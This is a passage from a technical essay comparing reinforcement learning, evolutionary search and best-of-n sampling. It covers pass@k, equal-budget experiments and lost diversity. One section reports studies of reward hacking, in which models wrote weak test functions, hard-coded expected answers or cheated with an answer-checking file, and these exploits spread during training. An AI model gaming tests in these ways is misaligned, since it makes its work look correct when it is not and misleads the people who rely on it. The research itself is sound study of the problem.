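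The pattern also held for exponential tilting and for larger proxies. With noise that flipped about a third of the labels, the R² values were still between 0.947 and 0.963. Plain log M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, with an R² of 0.990, but did significantly worse for the larger proxies without noise. Each fit had two free constants, so the experiment tests the shape of the curve but not the height of the predicted limit.

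The results support the independent model for selection, but they don't test whether training reaches further. Aouad and colleagues implemented exponential tilting by reweighting the same 8,192 stored responses that they used for best-of-n, so neither method could return a response outside that set or exceed 9 nats. They leave policy training to future work.

The data limit also depends on the assumption that quality is independent across responses. In the earlier example of a solution with 100 choices, where the score counts the right ones, about 3,000 comparisons between random outputs would almost certainly reveal the better option for every choice. A policy could then make all 100 choices correctly, a gain of 10 standard deviations, but the independent model would limit the gain to 4.2. Real responses also share features, so a reward model can learn what makes them good and score responses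 unlike any in its training data.

Even where the limit holds, it applies only to true quality. An exploit has a high proxy score and low true quality, so a limit on gains in true quality doesn't restrict how common the exploit can become. The limit also assumes all the information comes from comparisons chosen in advance, but training against tests or proof checkers provides new information with every batch.

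### Rare exploits that became common

Several experiments have tracked exploits as they spread through a policy. The simplest comes from Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). The company asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word. Training ran for 100 steps with a batch size of 128. The last column of the table is calculated from the company's figures.

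| Rewarded word | Starting frequency | Steps to reach 50% | Average growth in odds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 25% |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 26% |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 13% |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 14% |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | not reached (47.7% at step 100) | 7% |

For the two words that started above 1%, the odds grew at nearly the same average rate, as exponential tilting predicts. The odds of the rarer words grew more slowly. At the start, about four in five batches would have contained no story with "Tuesday", so most early updates could not reinforce it. All the starting frequencies are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that "Tuesday" appeared once in 640 samples and that its true frequency is very uncertain.

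Independent sampling could also have produced each of these words. About 400 draws would have a 48% chance of including "Tuesday" at least once, and the training run used 12,800. Training made the word common in single outputs, whereas best-of-n would need those 400 draws for every story.

Prime Intellect also found that the visible task affects how fast an exploit spreads. In separate tests with the same prompt and hidden incentive, the rewarded word took 38 to 77 steps to reach 50%, depending on how the company scored the visible task. It spread fastest when the visible task was almost impossible and slowest when the model could steadily improve at it.

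*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied exploits in programming on a much larger scale, with 325 training runs and more than 19 million rollouts. In one set of runs, a model could earn full reward by writing its own weak version of the function that tested its code. The paper defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts used an exploit. Runs with a higher starting rate of exploits did not always reach onset earlier, and repeated runs with the same settings reached it at different steps. Onset tended to come earlier with more rollouts per prompt, probably because larger groups are more likely to contain an exploit while exploits are still rare.

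Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that tracks the log-odds of correct and hacking outputs for each problem. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and it predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under new settings with an average error of 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs with the same model and settings had an error of 23.5%. The simulator lets success on one problem change the odds on others, an effect the one-number policy leaves out.

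These effects across problems may explain a result that exact tilting does not predict. In another set of runs, a program could earn full reward by passing only the example tests shown in the prompt. At first, most programs that did so were ordinary mistaken attempts, and far fewer clearly hard-coded the expected answers. Both kinds earned the same reward, so tilting would have kept the ratio between them fixed on each problem, but hard-coding came to dominate. It may have spread because a policy can apply it to many problems, whereas a mistake that happens to pass on one problem may not help on the next.

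Earlier training can also teach a model an exploit that reinforcement learning later amplifies. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and the file that checked the answer. Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The study then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, of which roughly 190 (1.2%) cheated. Their cheating rate was still close to zero when reinforcement learning began.

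The exploit then appeared within 100 steps in the models that learned it, and in two of them it peaked at 80% to 90% of rollouts during training. One of these, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up cheating on 96.3% of test problems when it always chose the most likely next token, and on 85.0% with ordinary sampling. Some models did not learn it, including Llama 3.1 8B, whose rate stayed near zero throughout. In a separate experiment with 2,000 fine-tuning examples, Khalifa and colleagues raised the share of cheating examples from 5% to 10% and 20%. Hacking started earlier at the higher shares, as expected if fine-tuning raises the exploit's starting probability.

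A milder case occurred in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the increase to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, that reward gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so the word was nearly 80 times as frequent there as elsewhere.

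During training, mentions also rose by almost the same proportion in outputs without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it. OpenAI found many examples containing the words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and describes a feedback loop in which rewarded outputs become training data and make the habit more common. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, and its use of the words rose again even though it never had the Nerdy setting.

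## Experiments that give each method the same budget

Running several methods on the same problem, with the same model and number of attempts, is the most direct test of how much feedback adds to a search. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested their own method this way. Their method, TTT-Discover, keeps training a language model on a single problem while the model tries to solve it.

The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Each run had 50 steps. In each step, the model made 512 attempts in eight groups of 64, with each group working from one stored solution, and then a single gradient update changed the weights. The baseline was the best of 25,600 attempts by the same model, with frozen weights and no stored solutions. On some problems, the researchers also ran OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, with the same model and the same number of attempts.

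### TTT-Discover against best-of-25,600

The gap was widest on TriMul, an operation in the protein-structure system AlphaFold. The task is to write the fastest possible kernel (a program for a graphics chip) for it. On an Nvidia H100, TTT-Discover's best kernel took 1,161 microseconds, while the best of 25,600 independent attempts took 5,390. The fastest human entry in a public competition took 1,371, and all of the top five were faster than the best independent attempt.

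| Problem | Better | Best human or standard method | Best-of-25,600 | OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriMul kernel, H100 (microseconds) | lower | 1,371 | 5,390 | – | 1,161 |
| Attention kernel, AMD MI300X (microseconds) | lower | 1,654 | 2,286 | – | 1,669 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | lower | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
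| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |
| AtCoder contest 39 | higher | 566,997 | 554,171 | – | 567,062 |
| AtCoder contest 58 (millions) | higher | 847.7 | 772.4 | – | 848.4 |
| Cell denoising, blood cells | higher | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Cell denoising, lung cells | higher | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

In each of the three mathematics problems, the model looks for a function that proves a bound on a constant. AtCoder is a site for programming contests. In the denoising task, the model writes a program that removes measurement noise from counts of gene activity in single cells.

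TTT-Discover beat best-of-25,600 on every problem, but sometimes by very little. On Erdős's problem about splitting the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size, the two bounds differ by 0.008%. TTT-Discover's solution could still be much rarer, because even tiny gains are hard to find near a record. Best-of-25,600 improved the human bound by 0.000021, and TTT-Discover improved it by 0.000051.

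In AtCoder contest 39, TTT-Discover scored only 2.3% higher than best-of-25,600, partly because the search began from a strong program. That program was based on one that had scored about 550,600. Best-of-25,600 improved on that score by roughly 3,500 points and TTT-Discover by roughly 16,400. On denoising, best-of-25,600 did about as well as the standard method, while OpenEvolve came within 0.02 of TTT-Discover.

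On Erdős's problem, best-of-25,600 also beat both OpenEvolve and AlphaEvolve's published bound of 0.380924. These results count against evolutionary search, but both comparisons are confounded. AlphaEvolve used different models, from Google's Gemini 2.0 family, and its budget is unknown. OpenEvolve's prompts become very long, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues caution that the context limit cut off many of its rollouts before the model finished responding. They left the prompts unchanged to stay faithful to OpenEvolve's design. OpenEvolve therefore had fewer than 25,600 usable attempts, though it still beat best-of-25,600 on both autocorrelation inequalities and on denoising.

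### Which part of the method did the work

TTT-Discover combines state reuse with training, so its results alone don't show which of them matters. Yuksekgonul and colleagues reran the TriMul problem with the same number of attempts but with parts of the method removed or replaced. The runtimes below come from their own evaluator, so the full method's runtime is 1,203 microseconds instead of the official 1,161.

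| Training objective | Each attempt starts from | Best runtime (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No training (best-of-25,600) | scratch | 5,352 |
| Average reward | scratch | 5,329 |
| Full objective, favouring the best | scratch | 5,274 |
| No training | a stored solution | 2,061 |
| Average reward | a stored solution | 1,986 |
| Favouring the best, with fixed strength | a stored solution | 1,484 |
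| Full objective, favouring the best | a stored solution | 1,203 |

Updating the policy alone cut the runtime by only 0.4% with the average reward and 1.5% with the full objective. State reuse without any training cut it by 61%. Adding training with the full objective to state reuse cut the remaining runtime by 42%, so this training helped far more when attempts could build on earlier ones than when each started from scratch.

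Reuse lets gains accumulate, as in the earlier example of a record program that needs ten improvements. Without it, an improvement found in step 10 helps the attempts in step 11 only through a small change in the weights. But when the weights were frozen, the search stalled even with reuse, and both the average and the best reward stopped rising. Training the weights let the search continue.

In principle, training from scratch could have reached much further. The full objective sets a target for each update that is log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the current policy, which is as far as keeping the best half of the attempts would move it. Fifty rounds of keeping the best half and copying it exactly would make the rarest top solutions 2^50, or about 10^15, times as likely. The run from scratch gained only 1.5%. Either one gradient step covers only a small part of the distance to its target, or hardly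 any of the kernels this model can write in a single response are faster, and the experiment doesn't show which.

The choice of objective matters because a single record barely changes an average. TTT-Discover rates stored solutions by their best results rather than their averages for the same reason. The reward is inversely proportional to runtime, and a kernel that gives wrong answers gets zero. Suppose half of the 512 attempts fail and the others are equally fast. Reducing the failure rate to 40% raises the average reward by 20%, while one new record that takes 5% less time raises it by 0.02%. Training on the average therefore mostly teaches the model to write reliable kernels.

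The full objective instead maximizes the logarithm of the average of e^(βR), where R is the reward. This weights rollouts as exponential tilting does, but β here multiplies the reward, so a larger β favours the best rollouts more strongly. No fixed β works well throughout training, because a large value makes early training unstable and a small one leaves almost no signal later, when the remaining gains are tiny. TTT-Discover recalculates β for each starting solution, which cut the best runtime from 1,484 to 1,203 microseconds.

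The ablation covers only one problem, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that more tuning might improve the weaker versions. Timings also vary between set-ups. In *HARNESSTTT*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) timed TTT-Discover's kernel at 1,291 microseconds on their own H100, 11% slower than the official figure. Timing noise could therefore explain differences of a few per cent between versions, but not a 61% reduction.

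### Other comparisons of reuse and training

Smaller models also depend on reusing earlier programs. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) combined an evolutionary store of programs with reinforcement learning on the problem being solved. When every attempt restarted from the initial program, reinforcement learning did worse than a frozen model that reused stored programs. Wang, Su and colleagues attribute this to the tiny chance of writing a very advanced program in a single attempt.

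With reuse in place, training helped. One of the paper's problems is to pack 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of the radii is as large as possible. After 200 steps of 512 programs each, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 2.35 over three runs with training and 2.03 without. With three times as many programs (307,200), the frozen model averaged only 2.10 and OpenEvolve reached 2.13. One table also lists the trained model at 307,200 programs, but with the same averages as another table gives after 200 steps, or 102,400 programs. The trained model therefore probably scored higher with a third of the programs, although each training step takes more compute.

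An 8-billion-parameter model came close to the best known packing even without training, and training added only 0.0006. Two checks suggest that the smaller model had learned something about improving programs. Rewarding it only for edits in the right format did no better than leaving it untrained. The trained model, with its weights frozen again, improved programs faster than the original, even on problems it had not trained on.

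*CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes best-of-n, which Wang and colleagues did not test. Its experiments used Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, with results averaged over three runs. The paper specifies a budget of 25,600 generations each for best-of-n, TTT-Discover, its own variant of TTT-Discover, and SimpleTES, which reuses earlier solutions but never changes the model's weights. TTT-Discover beat best-of-n on all six mathematics problems with both models.

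SimpleTES gives a rough idea of how much of that lead needs training. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it achieved between 83% and 97% of TTT-Discover's improvement over best-of-n, depending on the problem. With the larger model, the share ranged from 37% on one problem to more than 100% on another, where SimpleTES beat TTT-Discover. These are shares of the improvement in score, and the last few per cent may have been the hardest to achieve. The two methods also choose which solutions to reuse in different ways, so this comparison isolates the effect of training less well than the TriMul ablation does.

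Adding training to reuse did not always help. On denoising lung cells with the smaller model, best-of-n scored 0.638, TTT-Discover 0.647 and SimpleTES 0.712. OpenEvolve beat best-of-n on this task with both models, so the reversal seen on Erdős's problem did not recur.

Feng and colleagues' own method, CURIO, adds a reward for unusual token choices whose consequences a separate network predicts badly. It beat TTT-Discover on five of the six mathematics problems and tied on the sixth. For most problems, they chose the strength of this reward after trying several values on that problem, and the 25,600 generations do not include those trials. They also point out that methods given the same number of generations can still differ in tokens, time and training compute.

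A method can also learn from its rewards without training the model that solves the problem. Ma and colleagues trained a separate model to write a harness, meaning the instructions, tools and control code that guide the solver. They compared this with training the solver and with revising the harness without training. Each version started from the same model and used 320 rollouts. After 128 rollouts on the second autocorrelation inequality, the normalized scores were 0.90 for the trained harness writer, 0.41 for the untrained writer and 0.26 for the trained solver.

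The harness writer led even though it spent half of its rollouts writing harnesses, which left it at most half as many chances to test solutions. But 320 rollouts is an eightieth of TTT-Discover's budget, and the comparison rests on single runs. Ma and colleagues' main chart shows a best-of-25,600 result from gpt-oss-120b, taken from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, next to a kernel written by GPT-5.5, a stronger model, so it is not a matched comparison.

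### When best-of-n gets less information

Methods with equal budgets can also differ in what information they use from each evaluation. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compared best-of-n with Mind Evolution, an evolutionary method in which a language model criticizes and rewrites earlier answers. Both methods used Gemini 1.5 Flash and could generate at most 800 candidates per problem. Three of the four tasks involve planning trips or meetings, and the fourth, StegPoet, requires hiding a coded message in a poem or story.

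| Task | Solved by best-of-n | Solved by Mind Evolution | Average cost per problem (best-of-n, Mind Evolution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 55.6% | 95.6% | $0.47, $0.29 |
| Trip Planning | 77.2% | 96.2% | $0.10, $0.17 |
| Meeting Planning | 69.4% | 85.0% | $0.39, $0.52 |
| StegPoet | 1.0% | 46.5% | $0.19, $0.33 |

Costs differed even though the methods shared a limit of 800. Mind Evolution cost less on TravelPlanner because it could stop as soon as it found a valid plan, but it cost a third to three quarters more on the other tasks.

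A more serious difference is that Mind Evolution's prompts include the evaluator's written comments on what is wrong with a plan, which best-of-n doesn't use. Some of TravelPlanner's rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice, are missing from the problem statement and can be learned only from those comments.

Lee and colleagues measured how much this mattered by removing parts of Mind Evolution on TravelPlanner. Without the comments, success fell from 91.1% to 76.1%. When they also removed the model's criticism of earlier plans and the special instructions for it, success fell to 46.1%, below the 55.6% for best-of-n. So on this task, evolutionary search guided only by scores did worse than independent sampling. Like gradients, the comments indicate which way to change a candidate.

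### When best-of-n keeps up

The strongest evidence for best-of-n comes from Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. They gave each method $20 of model use on each of nine mathematics problems. Best-of-n matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system similar to AlphaEvolve, on four problems. A second simple method, which shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of their scores, did so on six. With 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems.

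Both simple methods used only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ShinkaEvolve also used two cheaper models from the same family. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematics problem, so luck may account for some of the results. Best-of-n did less well on ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, matching or beating a specialized evolutionary system on only two, while the method that reuses earlier programs did so on six.

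The budgets were also small. Fifty programs leave little room for improvements to accumulate, and $20 paid for between 500 and 800 generations of ShinkaEvolve. Gideoni and colleagues expect their results to hold at much larger budgets, and they cite later work in which a very simple evolutionary pipeline rivalled AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. But that pipeline built on earlier programs, so its success is better evidence for simple evolutionary search than for independent draws. Best-of-n with 25,600 attempts did worse than TTT-Discover on every mathematics problem that Yuksekgonul and colleagues or Feng and colleagues tried.

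Gideoni and colleagues also found that the set-up can matter more than the method. ShinkaEvolve found the same strong circle packing in all three runs with expert hints in its prompt, but in only one of three without them. On another problem, searching with the existing formulation improved the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. A better formulation then let every method reach 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. Hints and formulations change the starting distribution, so a comparison that gives them to only one method partly measures the effect of the hints or formulation.

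### What an equal budget leaves unknown

A comparison at equal budgets shows which method reached further into the tail, but it doesn't give the effective number of candidates, the n that best-of-n would need to match the other method.

If the best of 25,600 draws from the base model falls short of a result, this shows with 95% confidence only that the effective number is above roughly 8,500, not that it is above 25,600. If the chance of matching the result were one in 8,500 per draw, all 25,600 draws would still miss about 5% of the time. The failed run also sets no upper limit on the effective number. A kernel more than four times as fast as the best of 25,600 is probably much rarer than one in 8,500, but how much rarer depends on the shape of the tail. The effective number is infinite if the model could never write the kernel in one response.

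Researchers could estimate the shape by recording the best result after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 draws and extending the curve. But if the true number were a trillion, they would have to extrapolate across more than seven powers of ten from data covering only about four.

Success rates averaged over many problems are also hard to extrapolate. A single attempt by Gemini 1.5 Flash solves 5.6% of the TravelPlanner problems. If every problem had a 5.6% chance of being solved on each attempt, 100 independent attempts would solve 99.7% of them, yet up to 800 attempts solved only 55.6%. To match Mind Evolution's 95.6%, best-of-n would have to solve most of the remaining problems. It has no successes on those problems, so we can't estimate how many attempts that would take.

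## When sequential optimization reaches no further than sampling

Feedback helps a search only after some candidates have scored better than others. If a task scores success as 1 and everything else as 0, every attempt before the first success scores 0, so the optimizer can't use the scores to rank attempts. Until an attempt succeeds, reinforcement learning on that task amounts to independent sampling.

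### The wait for a first success

Under exponential tilting with a moving anchor, the odds of success grow by a constant factor at each step. If the base model succeeds once in a million attempts and the factor is e^0.1, or about 1.105, the success rate reaches 50% after about 140 steps. This calculation uses the average update over all possible rollouts, but a real run learns only from the rollouts it samples. At 512 rollouts a step, 140 steps produce 71,680 rollouts, which at the base success rate have about a 7% chance of including at least one success.

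The table compares the average wait for a first success with the time the odds would need to reach 50% in the idealized model.

| Base success rate | Average wait for a first success (steps of 512 rollouts) | Growth to a 50% success rate (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 2 | 69 |
| One in 10,000 | 20 | 92 |
| One in 100,000 | 195 | 115 |
| One in a million | 1,953 | 138 |
| One in a billion | 2 million | 207 |

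The wait for a first success is proportional to the rarity of success, while the growth time depends on the logarithm of that rarity. The two are equal at a success rate of about one in 55,000, and at lower rates the wait takes up most of the run. A run that ends before its first success has reached no further than best-of-n with the same number of rollouts.

A single success also raises the success rate only slightly. If the odds rise by a factor of e^0.1 only in steps that contain a success, the second success takes about 90% as long to find as the first. If the odds start at one in a million, success becomes common only after about 10.5 million rollouts, or 20,500 steps, and the first seven successes take half of that time.

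The best-of-n safety bound holds during the wait, provided that training on other outputs does not make the harmful ones likelier in the meantime.

### How many successes a run needs

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measures how many successes a model needs to learn a new action. In its text puzzles, an agent has to get past obstacles such as a locked chest. In most games a key opens the chest 80% of the time, but in a few the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is more likely to work.

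They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million such games. Depending on the version, players switched tools after two failures in between one decision in 23 and one in 23,000. They then applied GRPO, usually for 200 steps of 512 attempts each, with a reward of 1 for escaping the room in time.

GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues therefore calculated how many groups should contain at least one attempt that switches tools and wins. If a single attempt does so with probability q, a group of N attempts contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. Adding these probabilities over all groups in a run gives the expected number of such groups, which depends only on the base model and the planned training.

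This number predicted the outcome well across 400 runs. About one run in ten learned to switch when the expected number was 10, half did at 35, and nine in ten did at 80. Runs seldom learned only part of the skill. In one set of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine obstacles tested, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some.

When the switch appeared in at most one in 232 decisions in the games, none of 90 runs learned it. Training made the switch even rarer, cutting its probability by between a quarter and a half, because the key kept earning rewards. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then gave the one-in-232 models four or eight times the budget, and 15 of 20 runs learned the switch, compared with a predicted 15.1. The formula predicts that a switch ten times as rare would need about ten times as many attempts, so the number of attempts needed to get started grows in proportion to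 rarity, as it does for independent sampling.

Two of their results do not fit independent sampling. Nine of ten runs succeeded without restarts, but only three of ten did when the same budget was split into eight short runs, each restarted from the base model. Restarting would have made no difference if attempts before take-off taught the model nothing. In another run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned a general habit of switching on the other obstacles. An output can therefore become common without appearing in the rollouts for its own prompt, and in that case the best-of-n bound gives no protection.

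The figure of 35 applies to this puzzle and these training settings. Lower learning rates raised it by a factor of two to three, and the largest model had only 85 million parameters. If the same threshold held for a one-in-a-million success, a run would need 35 million rollouts, or about 68,000 steps of 512 rollouts each, for a 50% chance of learning it.

### A single winning string

The worst case for any search is a score that gives no partial credit. Suppose one string of L bits scores 1 and the other 2^L − 1 strings score 0. Until a search finds the winning string, each failed test rules out only the string tested. The next guess cannot depend on where the winner is, so the whole list of guesses could have been fixed in advance. If the winner is equally likely to be any string, a list of n different guesses contains it with probability n/2^L. A method that makes random choices does no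 better, because the same argument applies to each list it could produce.

Sequential search's only remaining advantage is that it can avoid repeats, which at most halves the average number of tests. For 30 bits, independent draws take 1.07 billion tests on average, and a search that never repeats a test takes 537 million. If the score instead counted the correct bits, the single-parent evolutionary algorithm would need about 230.

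A few milestones remove most of the difficulty because each stretch can be solved separately, as with the 30-switch lock. A single milestone after the first 15 bits cuts the search to at most 2 × 2^15 = 65,536 tests. The number of tests depends mostly on the longest stretch without a milestone, so a long task with one badly scored stage can be nearly as hard as a task with no partial credit.

### Partial credit and easier problems

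Milestones are easy to define for programming tasks, because a program can pass some of its tests and fail others. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used such milestones to train a model on problems it could not solve at all. They invented a programming language based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots, so that no solutions could have appeared in the model's earlier training data. On one family of problems, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each (a pass@128 of 0%).

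GRPO made no progress when it rewarded only programs that passed every test. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first, but the gains stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing all its tests. Sun and colleagues then continued training this model with the all-or-nothing reward. The full-pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

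The partial credit only had to make full solutions common enough to appear in a batch of 768 rollouts. If one rollout in a thousand succeeds, about half of such batches contain a success. The base model had no successes in at least 12,800 attempts, so its average success rate was almost certainly below one in 4,000. The effective number of candidates for this training run is therefore at least several thousand, and the experiment sets no upper limit on it.

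The TriMul runs that started every attempt from scratch showed that a graded score doesn't guarantee progress. Partial credit can also favour programs that pass the easy tests with methods that can't be extended to the hard ones, which may be why the share-of-tests reward stalled.

Easier problems can serve the same purpose as partial credit. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) studied a task on which the base model never sampled a correct answer. The baseline methods solved nothing in the test set, but adding easier versions of the task to the training data let the model learn the hard version. What the model learns from problems it sometimes solves can raise its success rate on the hard ones above zero.

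In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) chose problems by how many attempts the current model needed to solve them. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to ten problems it solved only after many attempts and ten it failed to solve in 256 attempts. They then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five base models and three sets of mathematics problems, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The teacher's solutions brought in knowledge from outside the base model, so this result does not show how far the model could have got by itself.

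### Whether training goes beyond the base model

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model cannot. Most of the evidence comes from comparing pass@k before and after training. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better at small k in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, but that base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Lucky guesses explain little of this, because when Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 school problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, they found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

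A crossover of this kind limits the effective number of candidates. If the base model's pass@128 is at least as high as the trained model's, it is also at least as high as the trained model's pass@1, so the pass@k estimate of that number is at most 128. The training runs drew far more rollouts than that, so on these benchmarks an independent-sampling model that set n equal to the number of training rollouts would overstate how far training reached. However, the trained model keeps its higher success rate on every later problem with no extra compute.

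Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found an even smaller number. They took 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model, always choosing the most likely next token, got wrong before training and right afterwards. For each problem, they drew 64 ordinary samples from the base model. It solved 23.5% of the problems in one attempt, 60% in four, 91% in 16 and all 29 in 64. The effective number is therefore about 4 by the average success rate, and at most 64 for all the problems together. With only 29 problems tested, up to a tenth of all such problems could still be out of the base model's reach.

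The figure is similar for factual recall. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models to answer factual questions without writing out any reasoning. No test question asked for a fact from the training set. The trained models with one or two attempts often matched the base models with 16 or 32, and by 256 attempts the gap had mostly closed.

Most of the gain still came from rare correct answers. Training only on questions that the base model had failed in all 128 samples, about 18% of the data, produced about 83% of the full gain, because the model eventually answered some of them correctly during training. But on SimpleQA, a benchmark where the models initially answered only about 4% to 5% of questions correctly, training produced no meaningful improvement.

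Other studies found that training extended what a model could solve. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL (2025), a project on prolonged reinforcement learning, which reported the clearest expansion on puzzles where the base model did poorly. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of programs. With 256 attempts, the trained model solved 96.3% of the problems and its starting model 85.7%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. Even with eight attempts, the trained model solved more problems than the starting model did with 32 times as many.

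Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both patterns in the same experiments. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps of 8,192 rollouts, and also trained a version of the Qwen model on both mathematics and programming. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1024. The other pattern appeared on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the Qwen model rarely solved, where training on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9%.

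| Benchmark and training data | Attempts per problem | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoxNet, Qwen, mathematics | 1,024 | 34.0% | 51.0% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen, mathematics | 1,024 | 27 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen, mathematics | 1,024 | 23 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| AIME 2025, Gemma, mathematics | 1,024 | 20 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| CodeContests, Qwen, mathematics | 1,024 | 238 of 377 | 240 of 377 |
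| CodeContests, Qwen, mathematics and programming | 1,024 | 238 of 377 | 228 of 377 |
| *AuXSpec* | 256 | 85.7% | 96.3% |

Some of these changes may be luck. On the 2024 paper of AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen lost two problems, one of which the base model had solved three times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once. One of the two gains on the 2025 paper rested on a single correct answer, although the other rested on 24.

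Changes in pass@1024 depend mostly on problems with a success rate near one in a thousand. Raising the rate on one problem from one in 4,000 to one in 250 lifts its pass@1024 from 23% to 98% but its pass@1 by less than half a percentage point. Cheng and colleagues prove that training can widen or narrow coverage just by making existing strategies more or less likely.

A rise in pass@1024 after training does not show that the base model could never have found a solution. On BoxNet, the base model would need fewer than 1,024 attempts to match the trained model's 9.9% success rate with one attempt, but more than 1,024 to match its 51% success rate with 1,024 attempts.

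The way researchers draw samples also affects these comparisons. Yue and colleagues and the *AuXSpec* study excluded the least likely tokens at each step, which together make up about 5% of the probability, so some outputs could never appear however many samples they drew. A solution that needs one of those tokens counts as out of reach for the base model, even though training might find it by sampling without the cut-off.

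Most of these results fit one pattern. If the base model already solves a problem within a few hundred attempts, training mainly makes success more reliable, and the effective number stays below a few hundred. If success is too rare to appear during training, the model learns nothing from all-or-nothing rewards. Between these two cases, training can make successes common even when hundreds of samples from the base model would miss them. Larger batches, partial credit and easier problems extend this middle range towards rarer successes.

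### Loss of variety

Trained models lose coverage because a policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so making one approach more likely makes others less likely. Suppose strategy A solves 70% of the problems in a benchmark and strategy B solves the other 30%. A base model that picks each strategy half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and solves nearly everything within 64 attempts. If training makes it choose A 99% of the time on every problem, pass@1 rises to about 70%, but pass@64 falls to 84% because the model tries B in only 1% of its attempts on the problems that need it.

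*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves a general version of this result. If each strategy is the only way to solve some of the problems, any shift between strategies that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem.

The proof assumes that each strategy's success rate on each problem is fixed, so it doesn't account for training that teaches the model to carry out a strategy better. The trade-off also disappears if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, or if the model can learn a separate policy for each problem. The trade-off was very small in *AuXSpec*, where training gained 33 problems and lost one.

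Cheng and colleagues looked for this narrowing in the models' answers. For each of 240 questions, they used a language model to classify the approaches in 16 answers from the Qwen base model and 16 from the mathematics-trained model. The average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 in the base model to 2.66 in the trained model. About 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach that did not appear among the base model's 16, but this is weak evidence that training produced new approaches, because an approach that the base model uses 5% of the time is missing from 16 samples 44% of the time.

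The losses can be large. One CodeContests problem requires an efficient program that sums the differences between all pairs of numbers in a long list. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts by sorting the list first. After training on mathematics and programming, the model failed all 1,024 times because every program it wrote was too slow. On another problem, the same training raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 74.

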